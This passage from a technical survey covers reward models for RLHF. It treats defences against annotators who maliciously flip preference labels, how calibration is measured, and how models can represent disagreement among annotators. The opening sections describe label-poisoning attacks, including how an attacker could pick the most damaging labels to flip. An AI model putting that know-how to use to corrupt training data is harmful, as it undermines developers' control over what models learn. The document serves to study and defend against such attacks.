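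Developers can instead inspect what the reward model has learned. *SAFER* (2025) breaks the model's internal activity into interpretable features and finds those that differ most between preferred and rejected responses. Developers can then remove comparisons that teach the model the wrong preferences. This requires extra training, and someone has to decide which preferences are wrong. An attacker can also use the method to find the labels that would do the most damage if flipped.

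A robust loss keeps all the data but allows for some labels being wrong. Suppose the developer assumes that 10% of labels have been flipped at random. If $p$ is the true preference rate for A, then the expected share of labels for A is $0.9p + 0.1(1-p)$. When 73% of labels favour A, the estimated true rate is about 79%. This estimate is right if the assumption holds, but if no labels were flipped, the reward model overstates the agreement by about 6 percentage points.

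This correction can make the effect of a targeted attack worse. If an attacker turns the 73–27 split into 27–73, the robust loss treats the remaining honest labels as probable errors, and the model predicts that 79% of people prefer B. A related defence, ALIBI, adds noise to the labels and then corrects for it statistically. It cut the success rate of one attack on product reviews from 100% to about 60% when a tenth of the labels were flipped, but Wu, Wang and colleagues found it ineffective in the chatbot experiment.

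They recommend dividing the annotation among more people. Their comparisons were drawn from a dataset produced by only 70 annotators, so four annotators could corrupt nearly 6% of it. An average annotator supplied about 1.4%, almost five times the share the attack needed, although a real annotator couldn't choose to judge only the comparisons that matter most.

Capping the number of labels each person can give makes an attack harder, even if nobody detects it. The cap should probably apply to each subject separately, since the number of votes on a subject can matter more than their share of all votes. With a limit of ten votes per subject, an attacker who needs 100 votes on one subject must run ten accounts. However, a cap requires the developer to recruit and train more people, or to verify that user accounts belong to different people, which reduces users' privacy somewhat. It also conflicts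 with methods that estimate each annotator's reliability or preferences, which need many labels from each person.

The other recommendation is to collect several labels for each pair and keep the majority's choice. Suppose 6% of annotators are malicious and all the honest ones prefer A. Taking the majority of five labels per pair, instead of a single label, reduces the share of wrong labels from 6% to about 0.2%. However, this requires five times as much labelling, and the majority label doesn't show how divided people are.

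Majority voting can also amplify the effect of malicious labels when honest annotators are closely split. If they split 60–40 in favour of A and the malicious 6% always choose B, the share of single labels for A falls from 60% to 56%. The share of five-person majorities for A falls further, from 68% to 62%, because near an even split a small change in individual votes produces a larger change in majority outcomes.

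A developer could use votes from users only to flag replies, which paid annotators would then check before they enter the training data. This would remove most of the attacker's control, but also much of the saving that makes votes attractive. Language models could check the replies more cheaply, but the results from Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that they would reject many of the corrections that only users can supply.

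## How the calibration of a reward model is measured

Defences against corrupted labels can distort a reward model's probabilities even while they protect its ranking. Developers measure how accurate these probabilities are by comparing them with people's choices on pairs kept out of training.

### From score gaps to a calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Developers calculate it like this:

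1. For each test pair, take the gap between the two scores and apply the logistic function. The result is the reward model's confidence that people will prefer the higher-scoring response. A gap of 1 gives 73%.
2. Group together pairs with similar confidence, such as all those between 70% and 80%.
3. In each group, work out the average confidence and the share of pairs in which the annotator did choose the higher-scoring response.
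4. Take the difference between these two figures, ignoring its sign, and average the differences over the groups, giving larger groups more weight.

With $n$ pairs sorted into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$, the formula is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\Big|\,\text{observed share in } B_m - \text{average confidence in } B_m\Big|.$$

Suppose 1,000 test pairs give these results:

| Confidence | Pairs | Average confidence | Observed share | Difference |
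|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 300 | 55% | 53% | 2 |
| 60–70% | 250 | 65% | 60% | 5 |
| 70–80% | 200 | 75% | 68% | 7 |
| 80–90% | 150 | 85% | 75% | 10 |
| 90–100% | 100 | 95% | 82% | 13 |

The weighted average of the differences is about 6 percentage points, so the ECE is about 0.06. This reward model is overconfident in every group. The ECE would be the same if the model were underconfident by the same amounts, so researchers often also plot the observed shares against the confidence in a reliability diagram.

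The result also depends on how developers group the pairs, which *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) describes as a well-known weakness. Errors can cancel out within a wide group. If a reward model gives 75% to two equally common kinds of pairs whose true preference rates are 95% and 55%, the group looks perfectly calibrated because the true rates average 75%.

Narrow groups can make calibration error look larger than it is, because each group contains fewer pairs. If a reward model correctly predicts 70% for a group of only 50 pairs, the observed share will still differ from 70% by about 5 points on average, by chance. The formula ignores the sign of these differences, so they don't cancel out across groups, and a small test set can make a perfectly calibrated reward model look miscalibrated.

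### When the winner always comes first

Preference datasets usually store the chosen response first and the rejected one second. A programmer can easily overlook this order when comparing the predicted probability that the first response wins with how often it did win. As Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) point out in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, the observed share of wins is then 100% whatever the reward model predicts.

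The 100 annotators who split 73–27 between A and B show how misleading this is. The data contain 73 entries with A listed first and 27 with B listed first. A reward model that correctly predicts 73% for A gives the listed winner 73% in the first set and 27% in the second, while the "observed" figure is 100% in both. Its error comes out at 39%. An absurdly overconfident reward model that predicts 99% for A does better:

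| Prediction for A | Error with the winner always first | Correct error |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 39% | 0% |
| 99% | 27% | 26% |

The naive calculation always favours more certainty about A, and a developer who used it to choose between reward models would pick the worse one.

Shen and colleagues correct this by entering every comparison twice, once with the winner first and the label 1, and once with the loser first and the label 0. In the example, A now comes first in 100 entries. The reward model gives A a 73% chance of winning each of these, and A wins 73. In the 100 entries with B first, it gives B a 27% chance, and B wins 27. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models by researchers at ETH Zurich, makes the same correction. Doubling the entries adds no evidence, because 1,000 comparisons still provide only 1,000 choices.

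The four-step method above also avoids the trap, because it orders each pair by score instead of by which item won. Shen and colleagues note that it gives the same ECE, although its confidence values run only from 50% to 100%. A chart that covers only half the range can therefore be correct. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which covers control tasks instead of language, has such charts because its data always put the preferred item second. The charts are sound if they show how often the higher-scoring item won. Showing how often the second item won would be meaningless, because in this data it always did.

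### Whose choices count as the truth

The correct calculation can still make the same reward model look good or bad, depending on the labels in the test set. Take many pairs on which people split 60–40 in favour of the response that the reward model scores higher:

| What each test label records | Labels for the higher-scoring response | Error of a 60% prediction | Error of a 99% prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
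| One random annotator's choice | 60% | 0 | 39 |
| The majority of five annotators | 68% | 8 | 31 |
| The majority of the whole population | 100% | 40 | 1 |

The 60% prediction is perfectly calibrated when measured against single choices. When the same preferences are summarized by the population's majority choice, the 60% prediction looks severely underconfident and the 99% prediction looks almost perfect.

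Of the annotator roles that Coyne distinguishes, the bottom row suits checking facts and the top row suits representing a community. In the second role, a test against majority labels would penalise a reward model for correctly predicting how that community's members are split.

In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of programs that classify images, skin lesions and pairs of sentences, first against the majority label and then against a label drawn at random from the annotators' answers. A program can look well calibrated on the first measure but be badly calibrated on the second. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the error on the second measure grows as annotators disagree more. They didn't test reward models, but reward models face the same problem whenever developers keep only the majority's choice.

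One label per pair, from a randomly chosen annotator, is enough to measure a preference rate, because the calculation averages over many pairs. Tao and colleagues found that correcting a program's confidence with a single annotation per example worked as well as using all the annotations. A developer who has collected five labels for each pair should therefore keep all five, or at least one picked at random, instead of only the majority vote.

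The annotators' preferences also have to be representative of those of the chatbot's users. If 20 workers supply most of the test labels, a low ECE shows that the reward model predicts those workers' preferences well, but it may still mispredict the users' preferences.

Using a language model as a judge to label the test pairs adds another difficulty. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) defines calibration relative to a target human population, whose preferences the judge may not share. Even a calibrated judge can have systematic biases. Suppose it gives response A a 70% chance of being preferred on a large set of pairs. People prefer A 60% of the time when it is the longer response and 80% of the time when it is the shorter one. If both cases are equally common, people prefer A 70% of the time overall, so the judge is calibrated on these pairs. A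 reward model trained on its answers would still overvalue length. The paper explains that the effect on the learned reward depends on how the judge's errors correlate with features of the responses.

### Scores that honest probabilities minimise

A reward model that gives every response the same score predicts 50% for every pair. In the doubled test data, exactly half of these predictions come true, so the model's ECE is zero, which means perfect calibration, even though it can't tell which response is better. Its results on the Brier score and the log score, two older measures of probability forecasts, would not be perfect.

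The Brier score is the average of $(p - z)^2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that a response wins and $z$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The log score is the average of $-\log p$, with $p$ now the probability that the reward model gave to the response that won. This is the logistic loss from training, measured on new data. Lower is better for both. On a pair that splits 60–40, single choices produce these averages:

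| Prediction for the more popular response | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.240 | 0.673 |
| 75% | 0.263 | 0.727 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 1.848 |

Both scores are lowest at the true rate. Statisticians call such scores strictly proper, and for the Brier score the reason takes one line. If $q$ is the true preference rate, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-z)^2\big] = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

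The second term comes from people's disagreement and doesn't depend on the prediction, so a reward model does best when $p = q$.

Neither score requires groups, so there is no group width to choose. Both scores also stay the same whichever response is listed first. In the 73–27 example, even with the winner always listed first, the Brier score is 0.197 for the 73% prediction and 0.265 for the 99% prediction, so the 73% prediction correctly scores better.

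Proper scores don't solve the problem of which labels to use. If every test label records the population's majority choice, then $q$ is effectively 1 for the popular response, and both scores are lowest at a prediction of 100%. Tao and colleagues point out that this affects fitting as well as testing, because minimizing a proper score on majority labels reliably produces the wrong probabilities.

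A reward model can improve its Brier or log score either by making its probabilities more accurate on average or by telling good responses from bad ones more often. Developers who want to measure calibration alone therefore also need the ECE or a reliability diagram.

### Changing the probabilities without changing the ranking

Rescaling the scores changes a reward model's calibration but not its accuracy, so developers can repair the probabilities after training. In a method called temperature scaling, they divide every score by a number $T$, the temperature, which they choose to minimise the log score on comparisons kept out of training:

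$$\min_{T>0}\; -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)}{T}\right).$$

A temperature above 1 pulls every prediction toward 50%, and one below 1 pushes predictions away from it. Suppose a reward model's gaps are twice as large as they should be:

| Score gap | Predicted rate | Observed rate | Predicted rate with $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 73% |
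| 4 | 98% | 88% | 88% |

A single temperature corrects all three rows, but it wouldn't if the errors differed between subjects. Suppose a gap of 2 should mean 88% on questions about cooking but only 62% on questions about politics. Cooking then needs a temperature of 1 and politics needs 4, so any single value is wrong for at least one of them.

Temperature scaling also has little effect on the policy. A developer who divides every score by 2 and halves the KL coefficient $\beta$ gets the same policy. Temperature scaling doesn't change best-of-N selection either, but it matters when people use the probabilities themselves, for example to decide which pairs need a second annotator.

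The labels used to choose the temperature matter as much as the labels used for testing. Tao and colleagues demonstrated this with a small neural network that sorted points into three classes. Two clusters of points were unambiguous. In the third, annotators split 70–30, so the majority label was always the same. Fitted to majority labels, the temperature came out at 0.62, which made the network more confident:

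| Test labels | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 3.25% | 1.11% |
| Labels drawn from the annotators' split | 6.26% | 9.64% |

The second figure is about what we would expect. If a third of the points lie in the ambiguous cluster and the network is nearly certain about a class that only 70% of annotators choose, that cluster alone adds about 10 points of error. The developer would have seen calibration improve by two thirds on the usual test.

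Corrupting the training labels can have a similar effect to raising the temperature. When Shen and colleagues randomly flipped 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated preferences, the ECE of the resulting reward model fell from 0.183 to 0.086. The flips pulled its predictions toward 50%, so it must have been overconfident before. Across four base models, the reward models kept 93% to 95% of their best accuracy. A lower ECE therefore need not come from better data. Dividing the scores is a better way to lower ECE than flipping labels, because it doesn't reduce accuracy.

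### Calibration by rank

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, use the word "calibration" for something else. They replace a response's score with its rank among the responses that the starting model would write to the same prompt. If $z$ is a random response from that model, the calibrated reward is

$$C(x,y) = \Pr\big[r(x,y) > r(x,z)\big] + \tfrac12 \Pr\big[r(x,y) = r(x,z)\big].$$

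A response that outscores 90% of the starting model's responses gets a rank of about 0.9. Any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores, such as temperature scaling, leaves these ranks unchanged.

Balashankar and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and used it to score 100 responses to each of ten random prompts. They plotted the scores against the ranks. For most prompts, the points lay far from the diagonal where scores and ranks would match. The researchers conclude that reward models are typically miscalibrated.

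This doesn't contradict the good calibration that Bai and colleagues reported in 2022 for reward models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data. The plot involved no human choices, so it can't show whether the predicted preference rates were right. A reward model that predicts those rates exactly can still fail the rank test. Suppose a prompt has 99 nearly equal good answers and one terrible one. Correct scores would bunch the 99 together and put the terrible one far below them, whereas ranks spread all 100 evenly between 0 and 1.

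Treating ranks as Bradley–Terry scores would make the predicted probabilities unreliable. The gap between the best and worst response would be about 1 on every prompt, which implies that people prefer the best response 73% of the time, whether they are actually unanimous or indifferent.

A rank of 0.9 means the same thing on every prompt, so ranks can be compared across prompts, unlike raw scores. Balashankar and colleagues trained policies on ranks. At a given KL divergence, these policies beat the starting model more often than policies from competing methods did, on both helpfulness and harmlessness. A larger language model judged the comparisons, and it agreed with human choices about 77% of the time.

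### What the published measurements found

The finding of Bai and colleagues is still one of the few that compare a reward model with the kind of human choices it was trained to predict, but it concerns a 2022 model tested on data similar to its training data. Most newer figures come from benchmarks whose designers mark one response as correct or better. A reward model gets no credit on these benchmarks for predicting that people will disagree, as in the bottom row of the 60–40 table.

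*RewardUQ* tested reward models built on two small language models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained them on UltraFeedback and tested them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark of response pairs. Every method they compared had an ECE below 0.1, which is encouraging because the test data came from a different source than the training data. But the researchers had first discarded any settings with an ECE above 0.05 on UltraFeedback, so the results describe carefully selected reward models rather than ordinary ones. The smaller model's predictions also clustered around 50%, where a low ECE is easy to get, and it was slightly overconfident when it favoured one response.

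*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a more dramatic improvement. Its reward model gives a probability to each rating from 1 to 9 instead of producing a single score. The researchers also trained a second version with extra labels that marked responses as good, normal or bad. On RewardBench, the results were:

| Model (32 billion parameters) | Accuracy in the calibration test | ECE |
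|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 baseline | 69.6% | 26.7% |
| With ratings from 1 to 9 | 81.0% | 10.6% |
| With the extra quality labels | 90.9% | 5.2% |

In this test, the researchers grouped the ratings into the same three tiers, good, normal and bad, and compared them with labels that GPT-4o and human reviewers had verified, rather than with a preference rate. The version with the lowest error had an advantage because it had trained on labels of exactly this kind. The baseline is listed under the name of a general language model, with no mention of Bradley–Terry training, so we can't treat the 26.7% as the error of a standard reward model.

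In the paper's main results, adding the extra labels lowered the share of RewardBench pairs ranked correctly from 91.3% to 88.9%, although the paper says the labels improved ranking as well as calibration. The accuracy figures in the calibration test presumably count correct tiers rather than correctly ranked pairs. If so, the extra labels improved one kind of calibration but made the ranking slightly worse.

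Thies and colleagues covered the most models. They measured the calibration of the Bradley–Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, a benchmark in which each prompt has four responses and one is correct. From the four scores, they calculated the probability that each response was the best, then computed the ECE over all these predictions, divided into ten groups. More accurate reward models tended to be better calibrated. This relationship was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. The researchers suggest that confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in the last two because a small slip can make a whole answer wrong.

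The formula in the paper's appendix divides each raw score by the sum of all four scores. Because Bradley–Terry scores can be negative, this can produce impossible probabilities. For example, scores of 3, 1, −1 and −2 would give the first response a probability of 300%. The researchers probably took the exponential of each score first, as the underlying theory requires, but the formula omits that step, so this needs to be confirmed before anyone relies on the results.

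Good calibration on pairs also doesn't guarantee good calibration on choosing the best of four. Thies and colleagues prove this with an example, restated here with colours. Suppose all six rankings of red, green and blue are equally common. A model predicts that a third of people rank them red, green, blue, another third rank them blue, green, red, and a twelfth hold each of the other four rankings. It correctly predicts a 50–50 split on every pair, but it gives green a one in six chance of being someone's favourite, when the true figure is one in three.

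## What the scores say when people disagree

A reward model can look well calibrated on average and still mishandle the pairs of responses people disagree about. Studying those pairs requires several people's answers to the same comparison, but many datasets keep only one label for each. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed two datasets that include every annotator's answer.

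In MultiPref, four people judge each of about 10,000 pairs and mark the better response as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rate each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers turned these ratings into preferences for about 12,000 pairs. They counted a pair as split when annotators preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. Annotators split on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. On 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, some annotators found one response significantly better while others found the other significantly better.

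### Why annotators split

Zhang and colleagues drew up a list of causes from 100 split pairs in each dataset, and three of them then classified 50 more from each. A pair could have several causes. The most common were:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
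| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |

The researchers conclude that most splits reflect people's own tastes and needs, and that developers are wrong to treat them as noise. But they inferred the causes from the responses without asking the annotators, and the researchers agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa just under 0.6). Many pairs that people agree on presumably also differ in length, so a difference in length may not explain a split. The researchers also didn't ask anyone the same question twice, so we can't tell how many of the splits came from people with no real preference.

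Another analysis of MultiPref gives some support to their conclusion. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, found that annotators took opposite sides on overall preference in 46% of pairs, but agreed completely about harmlessness in 87%. Carelessness alone should have affected both questions. But the contrast may exist partly because most pairs contain nothing harmful, which makes the harmlessness question easy.

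### Decisive scores on divided pairs

If a reward model registered disagreement, it would put the two responses in a split pair close together. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and checked the gaps on 500 unseen pairs from each dataset. One of them, which learned to predict average ratings from HelpSteer2, gave these gaps:

| Pairs | Average score gap |
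|---|---|
| Annotators agree on the better response | 1.57 |
| Most annotators call it a tie | 0.86 |
| Annotators split | 1.22 |
| Annotators split sharply | 1.34 |

Score gaps on pairs where people disagreed were closer to the gaps on pairs where they agreed on a preference than to the gaps on ties. The pairs with the sharpest disagreement had larger gaps than disputed pairs in general.

The researchers also used AUROC to measure how well a small gap identifies a sharp split. Here, AUROC is the chance that a random sharply split pair has a smaller gap than a random pair without such a split, so guessing gives 0.5. Every model that gives a single score did slightly worse than guessing, at 0.40 to 0.49, including two public reward models with 27 and 70 billion parameters. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

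A language model acting as a judge did no better, naming a winner in 74% of the split pairs in MultiPref and 73% of the agreed ones. This puts some sensible policies at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues picked the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge preferred compliance every time. In six others, one model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and the model that asked lost in five of them.

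### Indifference and division

Choices on a single pair can't distinguish an indifferent population from an evenly divided one, but comparisons with a third response can. Suppose half of users value a sarcastic reply at 3 and the other half value it at −3. Everyone values a plain reply at 0 and a friendly one at 1. If each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the preference rates are:

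| Pair | Preference rate |
|---|---|
| Sarcastic over plain | 50% |
| Plain over friendly | 27% |
| Sarcastic over friendly | 45% |

To fit the first pair, a reward model must give the sarcastic and plain replies the same score, so it must also predict that they do equally well against the friendly reply. In fact, the plain reply beats the friendly one 27% of the time and the sarcastic reply beats it 45% of the time. The sarcastic reply stays near 50% against both rivals because half of users like it much better than either and half like it much less, a split that a single score can't represent.

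### Training on the split itself

The simplest remedy is to keep the single score but train it on soft labels, the share of annotators who chose each response. The loss for each pair is then the usual logistic loss averaged over the annotators' labels.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, compared soft labels with majority labels by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on MultiPref. They tested the results on RewardBench, where one response counts as correct, and on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences:

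| Training labels | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier score | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 71.7% | 0.209 | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| Majority | 75.9% | 0.194 | 57.1% | 0.295 |

Training on majority labels worked better where there was a correct answer, while training on soft labels worked better for predicting people's choices. Always predicting 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25. On PPE-P, the majority-trained model did worse than that, and the soft-trained model did only slightly better.

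Soft labels make a reward model less confident, but not specifically about the pairs that divide people. When Zhang and colleagues switched from majority labels to every annotator's label on MultiPref, average confidence on preferences the annotators agreed on fell from 79% to 67%, while the AUROC for finding sharp splits between annotators went from 0.46 to 0.44. Soft labels are also noisy when there are few annotators. If the population splits 60–40, four annotators will all choose the same response about 16% of the time.

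### A mean and a spread

Instead of a single score, a reward model can output a distribution of how much different people value a response. In the distributional preference learning of Siththaranjan and colleagues, one version predicts a mean $\mu$ and a spread $s$ (a standard deviation) for each response, and treats people's valuations as a normal curve:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right),$$

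where $\Phi$ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. A larger spread pulls the prediction toward 50%. The other version predicts a probability for each of several fixed score levels. It then calculates how often a draw from one response's distribution beats a draw from the other's, counting ties as half a win. Both versions train on ordinary pairwise comparisons.

The researchers tested both versions on Anthropic's 2022 data, where some labels are for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They calculated the share of the variation in value that the means account for, and attributed the rest to hidden context. In the mean-and-spread version, this share was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the two combined. The method therefore detected the conflict between the two sets of labels without any information about which set each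 label came from.

Developers can use the spread to avoid risky responses by ranking them on a low percentile instead of the mean. On a normal curve, the 1st percentile is $\mu - 2.33\,s$. A harmful answer with a mean of 1.5 and a spread of 2 then gets −3.2, while a polite refusal with a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.5 gets −0.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers:

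| Reward model trained on both kinds of label | Scores the harmful answer higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Score levels, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score levels, ranked by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

These figures compare scores for pairs of ready-made answers, so they don't show how a policy trained on the scores would behave.

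Using a low percentile can also hurt the people it should help. A normal curve is symmetric, so a response that a few people badly need has the same wide spread as one that a few people hate. In the earlier example of college applicants, ranking by the 1st percentile would push down information about the Pell Grant.

A fitted normal curve can also give the wrong amount of disagreement. In the example with the sarcastic reply, the curve fits all three rates only if that reply has a spread of about 7.8, but the real spread is about 3.

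More detailed labels improve the method considerably. Zhang and colleagues trained a mean-and-spread model on all the annotators' answers, including ties and whether each preference was slight or significant. On MultiPref, the model had an AUROC of 0.62 for finding pairs that sharply divided annotators and an accuracy of 66%, compared with 0.55 and 53% for the 2023 training method. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted how many annotators would give each rating from 1 to 5 reached an AUROC of 0.65, which is clearly better than guessing but far from reliable for any single pair.

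### Fixing the scale with anchors

Fang and colleagues point out that comparisons alone can't determine both the means and the spreads. If two responses have means of 1 and 0 and spreads of 1, the formula predicts that 76% of people prefer the first. It predicts the same percentage if the means are 10 and 0 and the spreads are 10. Multiplying every mean and spread by the same number, or adding a constant to every mean, doesn't change any prediction.

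People compare only responses to the same prompt, so the multiplier can also differ between prompts. A spread of 2 on a question about politics therefore needn't mean more disagreement than a spread of 1 on a question about cooking.

Their solution is to add two fixed reference points, called anchors. Suppose people also say whether a response is at least acceptable (a value of 0 or more) and whether it is good (1 or more). If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the shares who say yes, and $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, the normal curve gives

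$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + s\,z_1,$$

where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the two reference values, here 0 and 1. If 84% find a response acceptable and 50% find it good, its mean and spread are both about 1. If only 60% find it acceptable but 50% still find it good, the mean is still 1 but the spread is about 4.

In the experiments, however, the anchor labels came from an existing reward model or a language model judge rather than from people. The model or judge scored each response, and the researchers set the two reference points at fixed percentiles of those scores. A single judge's score for a given response always falls on the same side of a reference point, so it contains no information about how people differ. The resulting spread may partly reflect how hard the judge's score is to predict, and the proof that two anchors are enough doesn't cover this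 case.

The anchors improved accuracy on RewardBench. After training on MultiPref with labels from one DeepSeek judge, the model reached 80.4%, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary reward model with soft labels. On the human preferences in PPE-P, it did slightly worse, at 58.2% against 59.3%. The baseline had no access to the judge's labels, so the RewardBench gain may come from copying a stronger model rather than from separating quality from disagreement.

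### Distributions with several peaks

Opinions about a sarcastic reply form two groups, which a normal curve can't represent. Wang and colleagues therefore use diffusion, a technique best known from image generators. During training, they add random noise to known ratings, and a small network learns to predict the noise from the noisy rating and a language model's representation of the response. To score a new response, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps. Repeating this from 32 starting points gives 32 scores, which can form any number of clusters.

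The researchers trained one version on 569,000 examples with ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They trained a second version on pairwise comparisons, which contain no ratings, so they assigned the preferred response in each pair a score 1 point above the other.

They then compared the first version's output with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2. On a scale from 0 to 4, its predicted helpfulness ratings would have to move by an average of 0.80 points to match the distribution of people's ratings. The average would be 1.03 points if every response were given the dataset's overall distribution. For correctness, the diffusion model did better on this measure but slightly worse on two others.

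Its output also had several peaks more often when people disagreed more about helpfulness:

| Human ratings of the response | Outputs with several peaks |
|---|---|
| Within 1 point of each other | 37.6% |
| At least 2 points apart | 55.5% |
| Both low and high | 63.2% |

The trend is in the right direction, but the model also produced several peaks for more than a third of the responses that people rated almost the same. A developer who used the peaks to detect disagreement would get many false positives. The human benchmark is also rough, because three to five ratings can look like two clusters by chance.

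The distribution of scores can help identify comparisons that a model may get wrong. When Wang and colleagues discarded the 30% of helpfulness comparisons with the most overlap between the two sets of scores, accuracy on the rest rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. A single-score model can also be used to discard comparisons, by dropping those where the two scores are close, so this result alone doesn't show that a full distribution is necessary. When no comparisons were discarded, subtracting part of the spread from the mean improved accuracy by less than 0.4 points.

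### Judges that state a percentage

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained language model judges to directly output the probability that people would prefer the second of two responses. They compared two ways of using 50,000 labels. One judge was trained to reproduce the observed split on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. The other was trained on 50,000 pairs with one vote each, using the reward $1-(p-z)^2$, where $p$ is the judge's stated probability and $z$ is 1 if the vote went to the second response and 0 otherwise. This reward is 1 minus the Brier score, so its expected value is highest when $p$ equals the true preference rate.

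For a judge based on Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, the results on new pairs were:

| Method | Squared error against the split | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the untrained judge to reason and state a probability | 0.107 | 0.087 |
| Temperature scaling of the untrained judge | 0.084 | 0.083 |
| Training on ten votes per pair | 0.097 | 0.097 |
| Training on one vote per pair | 0.076 | 0.088 |

Training on more pairs helped more than training on more votes per pair, although the two judges were also trained in different ways. Temperature scaling, which needs far fewer resources, had the lowest calibration error for this model. On a second base model, Qwen-2.5-7B, the judge trained on single votes was clearly best on both measures.

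A squared error of 0.076 corresponds to a typical error of about 28 percentage points. Ten votes measure the true split imprecisely, but even the largest possible correction for this leaves an error of about 23 points.

The votes also came from another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which answered as a series of invented people. In the only test against real people, the Gemma judge agreed with the majority choice of three annotators 73% of the time. That test compared only majority choices, so we still don't know whether the stated percentages match how real people split.

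These judges don't assume the Bradley–Terry model, so they can represent preferences that no single set of scores would fit. But a probability of 50% can still mean either that people have no preference or that they are divided.

### Several reward functions at once

The last remedy represents disagreement with a small group of reward functions, each with a consistent point of view. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, give each function $r_j$ a weight $\alpha_j$, with the weights adding up to 1. The group, called an ensemble, predicts a preference rate by adding the weights of the functions that rank the first response higher:

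$$\hat P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\, \mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big].$$

The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average of $(\hat P - P)^2$ over pairs of responses that the starting model generates is at most ε.

In the five-person colour example, the best single set of scores missed every preference rate by about 18 points. Two functions reproduce all of them exactly:

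| | Weight | Red over green | Red over blue | Blue over green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks red, green, blue | 0.4 | yes | yes | no |
| Ranks blue, red, green | 0.6 | yes | no | yes |
| Total weight in favour | 1.0 | 100% | 40% | 60% |

An ensemble with one reward function per annotator would be perfectly calibrated but far too large to use. Halpern and colleagues prove that $\lceil 1/(4\varepsilon) \rceil$ functions are enough to keep the average squared calibration error at or below $\varepsilon$, however many annotators or prompts there are. If we pick $k$ people at random and weight their reward functions equally, and a share $p$ of the population prefers one response, the share among the people we picked has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)/k$. The average squared error over random choices is therefore at most $1/(4k)$, so at least one choice of $k$ people must do that well.

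| Functions | Guaranteed squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.031 | 18 points |
| 25 | 0.01 | 10 points |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 5 points |

The proof shows that a good ensemble exists, but developers can't build one this way because they can't observe people's reward functions. The researchers also prove that unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble, even for a single prompt when every preference rate is known.

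### Removing extreme functions

A calibrated ensemble might include a function that most people would find repellent. To identify such functions, Halpern and colleagues measure how often each function disagrees with a random person about a random pair. They call a function an outlier if this rate exceeds $\beta$ times the lowest achievable rate, plus $(\beta+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For any $\beta$ of at least 2, outliers hold at most $1/(\beta-1)$ of the total weight. Removing them leaves an ensemble with a squared error of at most $\big(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + 1/(\beta-1)\big)^2$.

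These bounds are loose. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\beta = 5$, the threshold is 60 percentage points above five times the lowest disagreement rate. If the best function disagrees with people 10% of the time, the threshold is 110%, so no function can be an outlier.

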